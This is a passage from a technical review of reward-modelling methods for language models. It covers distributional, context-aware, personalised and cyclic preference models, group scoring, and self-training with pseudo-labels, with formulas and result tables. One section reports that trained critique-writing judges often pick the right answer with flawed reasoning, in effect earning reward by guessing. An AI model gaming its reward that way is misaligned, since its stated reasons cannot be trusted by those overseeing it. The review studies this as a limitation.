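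| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Without quality labels, the distribution did no better than a margin. The paper presents the ability to represent disagreement as an advantage, but its main experiments measure accuracy and calibration, not whether the predicted spread matches the spread of human opinions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) makes that comparison for another kind of distributional model. On HelpSteer2, its predicted distributions had several peaks more often when annotators disagreed more.

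Fang and colleagues use quality labels to pin down the mean and variance. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it clears a low bar $\tau_1$ and one for a high bar $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard bell curve that match the two pass rates, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With bars at 0 and 1, a story that passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the first rate is 69% instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

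In tests with a small Llama model trained on MultiPref, the plain Gaussian model scored 73.2% on RewardBench, slightly above Bradley-Terry's 71.7%. Adding anchor labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the Gaussian model's score to 80.4%. But on a benchmark of human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3%. The anchors all came from language models or another reward model, so part of the gain may come from copying a stronger model's knowledge. A single automatic score per response also contains no information about how much people differ. Anchors from several people would better test whether the variance measures differences in taste.

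### The mean or a cautious quantile

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so developers have to reduce the distribution to one. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared the mean with the 0.01 quantile, which the score exceeds 99% of the time. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this quantile is $\mu - 2.33s$.

| Model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
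|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring answers by the mean of the distribution did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model, so the protection comes from using a low quantile. This works here because the low end of the distribution reflects the judgement that an answer is harmful, and harm should often outweigh helpfulness.

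For a story, the low end of the score distribution reflects the readers who dislike it. Ranking by a low quantile helps readers who want to avoid a bad experience and hurts those who love divisive work, while a high quantile would do the reverse. For handwriting specimens A, B and C, the low quantiles are −1.16, −0.16 and −2.49, so C ranks below A even though 74% of judges prefer C.

Fang and colleagues also found that using lower quantiles to choose among candidate responses led to better choices, as graded by a single reward model. The test therefore doesn't show whether this caution served people with different tastes.

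### Writing the context into the input

A distribution shows that opinions vary but not which opinion applies to a given user. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, add the missing context to the prompt as text and train the reward model to judge responses in that context.

They split the error into two parts. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two responses in the user's context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the reward model's estimate. If the system works from an inferred context $\hat c$, then

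$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error in judging the responses when the context is known, and the second is the error added by inferring the wrong context. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue on behalf of a five-year-old, and an answer about a flashlight is 2 points better than a scientific one. Given the child's age, the model estimates a difference of 1.5, an error of 0.5. If the system infers an adult reader instead, the estimate is −1, and the wrong context adds 2.5 to the error. A more detailed context makes the responses easier to judge but is harder to infer, and in the extreme case the context states which response is preferred, so no judgment is needed.

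To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay on nutrition and history is preferred under one criterion, and an essay on the food industry under the other. Human checkers agreed with at least 95% of a small sample of the labels. The team then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model partly on these examples.

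| Test set | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Fine-tuned model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals, with a one-sentence criterion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversals, with a described scenario | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench, with system prompts | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, with a context GPT-4 inferred | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, with a context GPT-4 wrote after seeing the choice | 77.6% | 85.9% | 90.9% |

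The fine-tuned model judges well when it is given the context, but the Chatbot Arena rows show that inferring the context is harder. A context inferred from the prompt and responses added less than 2 points to the original model's score and less than 1 to the fine-tuned model's, which was 77.2% without any context. The last row is an upper limit because its context was written with knowledge of the choice and can reveal the answer.

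Reward models can also ignore a context that contradicts their usual preferences. If the instructions call for bad examples and higher ratings for poor responses, the ratings of a model that follows them should rarely match the ordinary preference. Under such instructions, the fine-tuned model's ratings still matched it on 52% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo's matched it on 39%.

Rubric-based reward models, such as those in *Open Rubric System*, extend this approach by judging responses against written criteria. Generating criteria for each prompt makes the assumptions behind a score easier to inspect, but the prompt often doesn't reveal who is asking. A rubric for a bedtime story can call for a gentle ending without any evidence that this reader wants one.

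The reward for training is then the score in the chosen context, or an average of the scores across possible contexts, weighted by their probability. Whoever writes the context decides whose preferences count. If a company writes that users want brief answers, a reward model that follows this instruction perfectly will favour brief answers even for people who like detail. An average gives little weight to the preferences of people in situations to which the system assigns a low probability.

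### Inferring taste from past choices

If a person's preferences haven't been written down as context, a model can infer them from the person's past choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons according to five invented user profiles, then infer each profile from a sample of those labels. The fine-tuned model's average accuracy was 53% without a profile, 64% with one inferred from 2 choices, 70% with 8, 76% with 32, and 80% with the original profile. Real people are probably less consistent than these profiles, and the model predicted one profile's choices with only 67% accuracy even when it had the full text.

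A mixture model infers taste without a written profile. It assumes that annotators belong to a few groups, each with its own scores. With two groups, the likelihood of all the choices by annotator $u$ is

$$L_u = \pi_1 \prod_i \sigma(d_{1,i}) + \pi_2 \prod_i \sigma(d_{2,i}),$$

where $\pi_k$ is group $k$'s share of the population and $d_{k,i}$ is the score gap that group $k$ assigns to comparison $i$. The products run over everything the annotator chose, which is why each label needs an identifier. Fitting usually alternates between estimating each annotator's probability of belonging to each group and refitting each group's scores with those probabilities as weights.

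Suppose half of readers score dark endings 1 point higher than happy ones, and the other half do the reverse. Their pooled labels split evenly, so a standard reward model learns a gap of zero. In the mixture, each choice of a dark ending multiplies the odds that the reader belongs to the group that prefers them by $\sigma(1)/\sigma(-1) = e \approx 2.7$. The probability is 73% after one dark choice and 95% after three in a row. Readers sometimes choose against their usual taste, so reaching 95% takes about six choices on average. With a gap of 0.5, it takes about 24.

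### One label per person or several

If each of these readers gives only one label on one pair, the split is even whether the gap is 1, 5 or zero. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved a general version of this result in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. An even split on a forced choice could come from two groups with stable, opposite preferences, from readers who choose at random, or from readers who consider the stories tied. We can't distinguish these cases even with unlimited anonymous labels on that pair.

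To separate all three, developers need repeat labels from the same people and a tie option, as in the audit described earlier. In the example, two different readers disagree 50% of the time, but a reader who judges the pair twice contradicts their first choice only 39% of the time. If nobody had a lasting taste, both figures would be 50%. Developers would need about 100 readers to judge the pair twice to distinguish this difference from chance, though they can pool the evidence from many pairs.

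In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that two labels per person are enough to estimate how much the score gap varies from person to person. They divide the covariance of the two labels by the squared slope of the logistic curve. For the readers of dark and happy endings, this gives $0.053/0.0625 = 0.85$, near the true variance of 1. They use the estimate to correct DPO for differences between users. In simulations, this correction moved the policy towards the one with the highest average reward.

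Anonymous labels can sometimes reveal groups if annotators compare enough responses. In their review of the Bradley-Terry model, Fang and colleagues cite a proof that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry groups is almost always recoverable from five or more responses, provided that people compare every pair. The number five is plausible because five responses give ten win rates to fit nine unknowns (four score differences for each group and one group's share), while four responses give only six win rates for seven unknowns. The result requires precise win rates and groups that follow the model exactly, conditions that preference data seldom meets. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that two-way choices are generally not enough to recover hidden groups, and they recommend collecting three-way preferences.

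### How many comparisons per person

Recent methods usually replace fixed groups with a continuous description of each user. *EpiPersona* (2026), for example, infers a hidden persona from a user's past choices and feeds it into a reward function shared by all users. Because the function is shared, each user's few labels are needed only to place that user among known tastes.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, start with several expert models, each specialised in a different reward, and use a user's choices to infer how to weight them when merging them into one model. With 100 comparisons per simulated persona, the merged models won 91.7%, 77.1% and 64.3% of decided comparisons against an equal-weight merge. The method also gives 90% intervals for the weights. With 10 and 25 comparisons, these contained the true weights about 89% of the time, in simulations that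 matched the method's own assumptions. Ten comparisons may therefore be enough to estimate the uncertainty about a user's taste, even if they are too few to learn the taste itself.

Other evidence of a user's preferences may be easier to collect than comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a ranker that uses a profile of the user's existing content instead of preference labels. It matched VPL, which infers a hidden user vector from labelled choices, on all three datasets. However, the evaluation measured word overlap with reference texts, which is a narrow test of whether a user would like the result.

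Personalised models have more parameters, so they can improve for reasons unrelated to personal taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) checks for this by scoring each user's held-out choices with a reward fitted to a different, randomly chosen user. Only the accuracy gained over that control counts as personalisation.

### From several scores to one reward

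If the policy's input identifies the user's group, developers can train it on that group's score. Otherwise, training on group scores amounts to training on their average, because the same response to the same prompt gets different rewards for users in different groups. The table applies the possible rules to the college example, where grant information is worth 10 to a fifth of users and nothing to the rest.

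| Reward used for training | Ranked first | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | Essay tips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 quantile | Essay tips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the worst-off group | Essay tips | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the group scores | Grant information | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Score of the user's own group | Depends on the group | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

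The cautious quantile doesn't help the minority here, because it depends only on the people who value a response least. Group-specific scores serve everyone best, but only if the system identifies the group correctly. Treating a low-income student as a typical user loses 9 points, while the opposite mistake loses 1, so the system should offer grant information whenever the chance that a user needs it exceeds 10%.

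Shirali and colleagues argue for using the average score when one policy has to serve everyone. The alternative worst-off rule picks the response whose lowest group score is highest, so it depends on the level of each group's scores, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose one group scores two responses 3 and 1, and a second group scores them 0 and 1. The worst-off rule picks the second response. Adding 10 to both of the second group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but the rule now picks the first response. The average picks the first response in both cases.

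Averaging the group scores can also avoid bland compromises. In another of their examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The standard fit ranks medium summaries first, while the average ranks them last, which favours users with strong preferences over those with mild ones.

Developers can fit a reward model for each group, average the scores and use the averages to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This takes more training and storage, and if a group always makes the same choice, the method still can't recover how strongly that group feels.

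## Comparing responses directly and allowing cycles

Personalised reward models can give each person different scores, but each person's scores still put the responses in a single order. No single order fits a cycle. Suppose story A beats story B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of judgements. Every story then wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, which averages 50%. The Bradley-Terry fit has to match these averages, so it gives all three stories the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$ per comparison. A model that predicted 70% for each pair would reach

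$$-0.7\log 0.7 - 0.3\log 0.3 = 0.611.$$

Ranking the three stories also lowers accuracy, because any ranking gets at least one pair backwards. It therefore matches at most 57% of the labels, compared with 70% for a model that represents the cycle.

### Reading both responses together

The most direct solution is to put the prompt and both responses into one input and train a language model to predict the winner. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two designs. One adds a layer that classifies the pair, and the other has the model output "1" or "2" and uses the probability of that token. Because the network processes both texts at once, it can learn any pattern of wins and losses.

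The drawback is that comparing every pair among $K$ responses takes $K(K-1)/2$ runs, which is 10 for 5 responses but 124,750 for 500. A knockout tournament needs only $K-1$ runs, but when preferences are cyclic, its result depends on which responses meet first. If A and B meet first, C wins 58% of the time because its most likely opponent in the final is A, which it usually beats.

These models can also favour the response in a particular position, as other language model judges do. Zhang and colleagues note that shuffling the order of responses during training reduces the problem but leaves the predictions highly asymmetric. Averaging the predictions over both orders cancels a constant position effect but doubles the computation.

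### Judges that write a critique first

A generative reward model can write a critique of both responses before it names a winner. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for naming the response that people chose. Since there are only two possible answers, a model can earn this reward by guessing.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that 20% to 30% of judges' correct choices came with flawed critiques. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter judge. In mathematics, where guessing rarely works, correct answers seldom came with invalid reasoning.

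The team then gave judges a bonus if they chose correctly and their main points overlapped with those in a human critique. This improved two small judges on held-out comparisons from HelpSteer3. Human critiques are expensive, so the team also trained a second model to predict the bonus for comparisons without them.

To check the overlap measure, the team labelled 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini identified the sound ones with 86% accuracy when it measured each critique's overlap with human critiques, but only 49% when it judged each critique directly.

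When preferences are subjective, the judge's critique can differ from a human's without being flawed. In one of the paper's examples, two messages try to comfort a friend who has lost his job. The judge called one message too sombre, while the human critic objected that the other dismissed the friend's feelings. Both objections are reasonable, but the bonus would train the judge to give only the human critic's reason.

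### A vector for each response

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model can represent cycles without running the network on every pair. It gives each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response $i$ has the vector $(p_i, q_i)$, and the log-odds that the first response beats the second are

$$s(y_1 \succ y_2) = \lambda\,(q_1 p_2 - p_1 q_2).$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the model can't favour a response because of its position. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of formula to a classical generalisation of expected utility that allows cyclic preferences.

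If the vectors have length 1 and point at angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the formula becomes $\lambda\sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$. Placing story B at 0°, A at 120° and C at 240° puts each story 120° ahead of the one it beats, and $\sin 120° = 0.866$. A 70% win rate corresponds to log-odds of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, so the scale $\lambda$ must be $0.847/0.866 = 0.98$. With these values the model predicts 70% for all three pairs and reaches the minimum loss of 0.611.

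The full model adds up several of these two-dimensional products and calculates the scale of each from the prompt. With enough dimensions, it can represent any set of pairwise preferences among a fixed number of responses. Giving each response the vector $(1, r_i)$ produces the Bradley-Terry model. Vectors of length 1 can't take that form exactly, but they can approximate it within a narrow range of angles, where the sine of the angle between two vectors is close to the angle itself. The network runs once per response, so 500 responses need 500 runs plus some quick arithmetic.

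Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback's ratings. In one such cycle, A might be rated above B for honesty, B above C for helpfulness, and C above A for honesty. The General Preference Model got 100% of the preferences right on all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63%. The Bradley-Terry result is better than it looks, because no ranking can get more than two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle right.

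The experiment shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them. The team trained the model on each small dataset for 50 passes and tested it on different pairs from the same dataset. The cycles come from hidden context, and would disappear if the prompt included the criterion for each pair.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A single plane can't represent a cycle of three stories together with a fourth story, D, that beats all three. The three stories have to be spread around the whole circle, but D can only beat stories within one half of it. Extra dimensions can solve this, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any fixed number of dimensions, some arrangements of a cycle make it impossible for another story to beat every story in the cycle.

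Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

$$s(y_1 \succ y_2) = \underbrace{r_1 - r_2}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,(q_1 p_2 - p_1 q_2)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

If D scores 3 and A, B and C each score 0, the cyclic part can lower D's lead over any of them by at most 0.98. D therefore beats each of them at least 88% of the time, and the cycle among A, B and C remains.

In theory the split is unique. A response's transitive score is its average log-odds against all responses, and the cyclic part is whatever the differences between scores leave unexplained. The score is like a Borda count, but it averages log-odds instead of probabilities. For A, B and C the averages are all zero, so the preferences among them are entirely cyclic.

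The trained model doesn't separate the parts completely. The vectors should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking.

### When no response is best

A policy that always writes the same story from the cycle loses to another story 70% of the time. Developers can instead look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

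$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$. Munos and colleagues introduced this objective for language models in 2023 as Nash learning from human feedback. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither of two competing policies can improve its win rate by changing what it writes. For the 70% cycle, the equilibrium policy writes each story a third of the time, and every story then wins exactly half its comparisons with that policy.

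The equilibrium can differ sharply from the Bradley-Terry ranking. Suppose C beats A 90% of the time and the other two rates stay at 70%. The average win rates are 60% for C, 50% for B and 40% for A, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks C first. But a policy that always writes C loses to B 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each.

If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always writes it. In the colour example, it picks blue whether or not green is available, unlike the Borda count. For the college chatbot, though, it always gives essay tips, so it does no better for the minority than the standard fit.

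Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) is one way to train towards the equilibrium. In each round, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the policy's other responses. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Responses with above-average win rates become more likely. The theoretical guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. The latest policy can keep circling, because a policy that mostly writes A favours C in the next update, then B, then A again. Huang and colleagues nevertheless evaluate the latest policy, after at most three rounds.

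Random variation may be acceptable for stories, but it works much less well than tailoring responses to the reader. If the cycle comes from three equal groups with different rankings, the equilibrium policy gives each reader their favourite only a third of the time, while a policy conditioned on the reader's group can do so every time.

### Real cycles or better training

Zhang and colleagues reported that their model beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench by 7.4 points with a small Gemma model and by 1.3 points with a larger Llama model. Huang and colleagues retrained all the models and found much smaller differences. The table shows the best result for each type of model.

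| Benchmark and base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.9 | 82.3 | n/a |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B (Huang and colleagues) | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6 | 91.9 | n/a |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B (Huang and colleagues) | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
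| RewardBench 2, Llama 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

Most of the original 7.4-point lead came from a weak baseline. Huang and colleagues divided every model's scores by 0.1 inside the loss, but Zhang and colleagues list this setting only for their own model. That may be why the Bradley-Terry model did better the second time. The vector models also had an advantage in both papers, because each team tried several vector sizes and the table shows the best one.

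These benchmarks test whether a model scores better answers above worse ones. A single ranking is enough to do that perfectly, so representing cycles can't directly raise a model's score. Any gain must come from better training or from features that also help with ranking, and the prompt-dependent scale may be one of them. Without it, the hybrid's score with Gemma on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.6 to 56.5, almost the same as the General Preference Model's.

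The remaining differences are also small compared with the variation between versions of the hybrid. Removing the length limit on the vectors lowered one Llama version's score by 1.0 point and raised another's by 0.6. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it led the best baseline by 1.0 point with both base models. The percentages are consistent with a test of 102 questions, so each lead amounts to one question.

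Results from training policies are mixed. In all four of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, policies trained for three rounds with the General Preference Model had higher AlpacaEval win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry. They also wrote longer responses, and when the benchmark corrected for length, their win rates were lower than those of the Bradley-Terry policies in all four comparisons.

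With preferences from the Gemma model, the hybrid's policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.8%, compared with 40.1% for Bradley-Terry. With preferences from the Llama model, the rates were 41.9% and 40.6%.

However, these results came from a schedule that gives the cyclic part less weight than the transitive part. In round $t$, the schedule multiplies the transitive part by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$, so the cyclic part's weight is 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With the Llama preferences, equal weights gave a win rate of 40.6%, and the reverse schedule, which emphasises the cyclic part, gave 38.7%. Switching the cyclic part off in every round would show whether it contributes anything.

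Overall, the evidence points more to differences in training and architecture than to cycles in people's preferences. A better test would collect repeated votes on all three pairs in each of many sets of three stories, then compare the models' losses on held-out votes. One of those models should be a Bradley-Terry model with the same prompt-dependent scale. Any gain from representing cycles would probably be small. If one set in 20 contained a cycle as strong as the 70% example and the rest fitted a ranking, doing so would lower the average loss by only 0.004.

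### Scoring a group of replies together

Comparing responses directly can also help when cycles aren't a concern. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If a group's only two responses score 0.80 and 0.81, the results are −1 and +1, just as they would be for 0.2 and 0.9. A small error in a judge's scores can therefore have a large effect on training when the responses are similar.

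*CPO* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in role-play with Comparative Policy Optimization. A language model judge scores all 16 sampled replies together, relative to one another. The rest of the method is close to GRPO, with an added penalty for overlong replies.

The team collected human scores for five replies in each of 50 dialogues. Scoring the replies together raised the judges' correlation with these scores by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for the Qwen model that provided the training rewards.

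The improvements in the trained policies were smaller. Both benchmarks in the table measure role-play in Chinese.

| Base model | Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | Comparative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | CharacterEval | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Qwen 7B | CharacterBench | 3.33 | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Qwen 14B | CharacterEval | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Qwen 14B | CharacterBench | 3.57 | 3.55 | 3.59 |
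| Llama 8B | CharacterEval | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Llama 8B | CharacterBench | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.36 |

Comparative Policy Optimization beat GRPO in every comparison, but two of the three models scored the same on CharacterEval after training as before. Ye and colleagues also used the judge's scores to choose the best and worst replies for DPO. With Qwen 7B, DPO scored 3.29 on CharacterEval when the judge scored replies separately and 3.47 when it scored them together, which is higher than Comparative Policy Optimization's 3.36.

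Three graduate students also compared 15-turn conversations and preferred the new method to both GRPO and the starting model, though by a smaller margin than a language model judge did. The students agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.473.

Joint scoring lets a reply's score depend on the other replies in its group, which Bradley-Terry rules out. For example, a warm reply may score higher among cold replies than among other warm ones. Cycles within a group are still impossible, because each reply gets one score. The judge could also favour replies near the start or end of the list, so developers should shuffle the order.

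### Letting annotators call two responses incomparable

Sometimes an annotator finds one story funnier and the other more moving, and can't say which is better overall. A forced choice hides this conflict, and "about the same" doesn't describe it accurately. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds "incomparable" as a fourth label, alongside a win for either response and a tie.

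Their model gives each response a separate utility for each objective. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first response's advantage on each. The probability of a label is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Second is better | $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$ |
| Equal | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\beta + \gamma\,\lvert\delta_1 - \delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2}$ |

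The next table uses $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Advantage in humour and warmth | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| 3 and 3 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 3 and −3 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 95% |

If annotators had to pick a winner, the first and third rows would both produce an even split. The extra label distinguishes two similar stories from two stories with opposite strengths.

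With one objective and no "incomparable" option, the model reduces to Davidson's model of ties. Even with several objectives, the labels that name a winner follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the sum of the utilities as the score. The model therefore can't represent cycles. Under its assumptions, developers who discard incomparable pairs can still estimate that sum correctly, but they lose information about where the objectives conflict.

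The extra label makes training harder. "Incomparable" fits advantages of 3 and −3 as well as it fits −3 and 3, but not the midpoint, where both are zero. The loss therefore has two low points with a rise between them, and training can get stuck in a poor solution. Drago and colleagues proved that every model with these properties has this difficulty when there are two or more objectives.

Developers also can't fully identify the objectives from the labels. With two objectives, they can't tell which is humour and which is warmth, or how large the conflict is in absolute terms. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the labels equally well. Developers have to choose the number of objectives in advance.

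Drago and colleagues illustrate the model in a simulated grid world, so its value for judging text is untested. Annotators might also use "incomparable" to avoid a hard decision. The audit's repeat test would show whether they apply the label consistently.

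## Adding comparisons that nobody has labelled

Language models can write any number of responses, but people need time to compare them. Several teams therefore let a reward model label extra pairs itself, a method called self-training. The model's labels are called pseudo-labels. The general procedure has four steps.

1. Train a first reward model, the seed model, on the labelled comparisons.
2. Score the responses in each unlabelled pair, and label the higher-scoring one as chosen.
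3. Keep only the pairs where the model's predicted probability passes a threshold.
4. Retrain on the human labels and these pseudo-labels together, then repeat from step 2.

The third step is needed because a model can't learn by repeating its own predictions. If developers used each predicted probability as a soft label, the net push on the score gap, $p - \sigma(d)$, would be zero for every pair. The model can still learn about new text from pairs where its prediction is confident. For example, if people have rejected replies that contradict a character's profile, the model can recognise such replies in new pairs and learn what else they have in common.

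In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1.39. They hid most of the labels in a collection of about 700,000 comparisons and trained for three rounds. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels used | 43,750 | 175,000 |
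| Seed model | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| After round 1 | 79.0% | 55.3% |
| After round 2 | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| After round 3 | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| Trained on all the human labels | 86.2% | 65.8% |

Pseudo-labels closed most of the gap between the seed model and a model trained on all the human labels. But most RewardBench pairs have a clearly better answer, so this is weak evidence that pseudo-labels work for matters of taste. Self-training also didn't fix some of the seed model's faults. The Gemma seed model was right on only 36% of the hard chat pairs, and three rounds of self-training didn't change that. Training on all the human labels raised accuracy only to 37.5%, so self-training didn't cause this fault.

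### Threshold, rounds and share of pseudo-labels

| Choice | Case for a low value | Case for a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Adds more pairs, including closer ones | Fewer pseudo-labels are wrong |
| Number of rounds | Errors have less time to build up | A better model can label pairs that the seed model couldn't |
| Share of pseudo-labels | Human judgements keep more influence | Training covers more kinds of text |

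In the Gemma runs, pseudo-labels made up 43.5% of the training data in the first round and about 57% in each of the next two. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave human labels 60% to 80% of the weight in the loss and used thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Accuracy changed little when they varied either setting on one dataset. They also restarted the model and replaced every pseudo-label in each round, which keeps an early mistake from becoming permanent.

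*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) changes the filter as training progresses. The model estimates the probability that each response is good. The method first keeps pairs with one response above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs pass, it keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3. It stops when too few pairs pass this second test.

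This raised accuracy by an average of 7.88 points across four datasets and three models, starting from 15% of the human labels. The resulting accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of models trained on all the labels. However, the seed models had a lot of room to improve, with accuracies of 56% to 59% on HH-RLHF.

The first round added 4.5 points on average. The second, which used the same filter, helped least and made one model worse. Switching to the second filter in the third round brought further gains, which Huang and colleagues attribute to harder pairs. The second filter does admit pairs in which both responses look good or both look bad, but only if the model still scores one clearly higher than the other. The first filter would accept much closer probabilities, such as 0.56 and 0.44.

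### ChARM's filter and rewritten replies

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, applied self-training to role-play. They started with 4,873 expert comparisons for knowledge consistency and 4,600 for attractiveness, plus a pool of 20,000 unlabelled pairs. For each pair in the pool, they calculated

$$Q = d + m,$$

where $d$ is the score gap and $m$ is the act-adaptive margin, which is positive when the chosen reply is more predictable than the rejected one. Both terms change sign if the replies swap places, so each pair needs a provisional chosen and rejected reply before filtering. Two thresholds then divide the pool into three sets:

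- Pairs above the upper threshold form the "precise" set and go straight into the training data.
- Pairs between the thresholds form the "uncertain" set and wait for the next round.
- Pairs at or below the lower threshold form the "difficult" set. They join the training data after the team has made the rejected reply worse.

The team can give the reply to the wrong character or delete its gestures, as in the earlier examples. A strong language model can also rewrite the reply to be less fluent and engaging, for example by changing Doraemon's angry refusal to "I'm not helping you this time." After each retraining, the team runs the filter again on the uncertain set, until few pairs remain or accuracy stops improving.

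This filter counts predictability twice. As shown earlier, training with the act-adaptive margin already adds $m$ to the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap, so $Q$ is roughly that gap plus $2m$. Suppose 73% of people prefer the chosen reply in each of two pairs, which is a gap of 1. If the chosen reply's language-modelling loss is 0.6 lower than the rejected reply's, $Q$ is 2.2. If it is 0.6 higher, $Q$ is −0.2. With thresholds of 0 and 1.5, the first pair would join the training data unchanged, while the second would count as difficult. The method would then replace the second pair's rejected reply, which 27% of people preferred, with a deliberately bad one.

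### Accuracy by round

Fang and colleagues tested self-training with two amounts of seed data. Each cell shows agreement with human labels, followed by the number of training pairs for the two separate quality models.

| Round | Knowledge consistency | Attractiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2,250 labels | 60.2% (2,250) | 57.4% (2,250) | 58.8% |
| 1 | 61.2% (3,176) | 58.6% (3,505) | 59.9% |
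| 2 | 61.6% (3,722) | 60.8% (4,181) | 61.2% |
| 3 | 61.4% (4,225) | 61.6% (4,627) | 61.5% |
| 4 | 62.8% (4,535) | 61.4% (4,904) | 62.1% |
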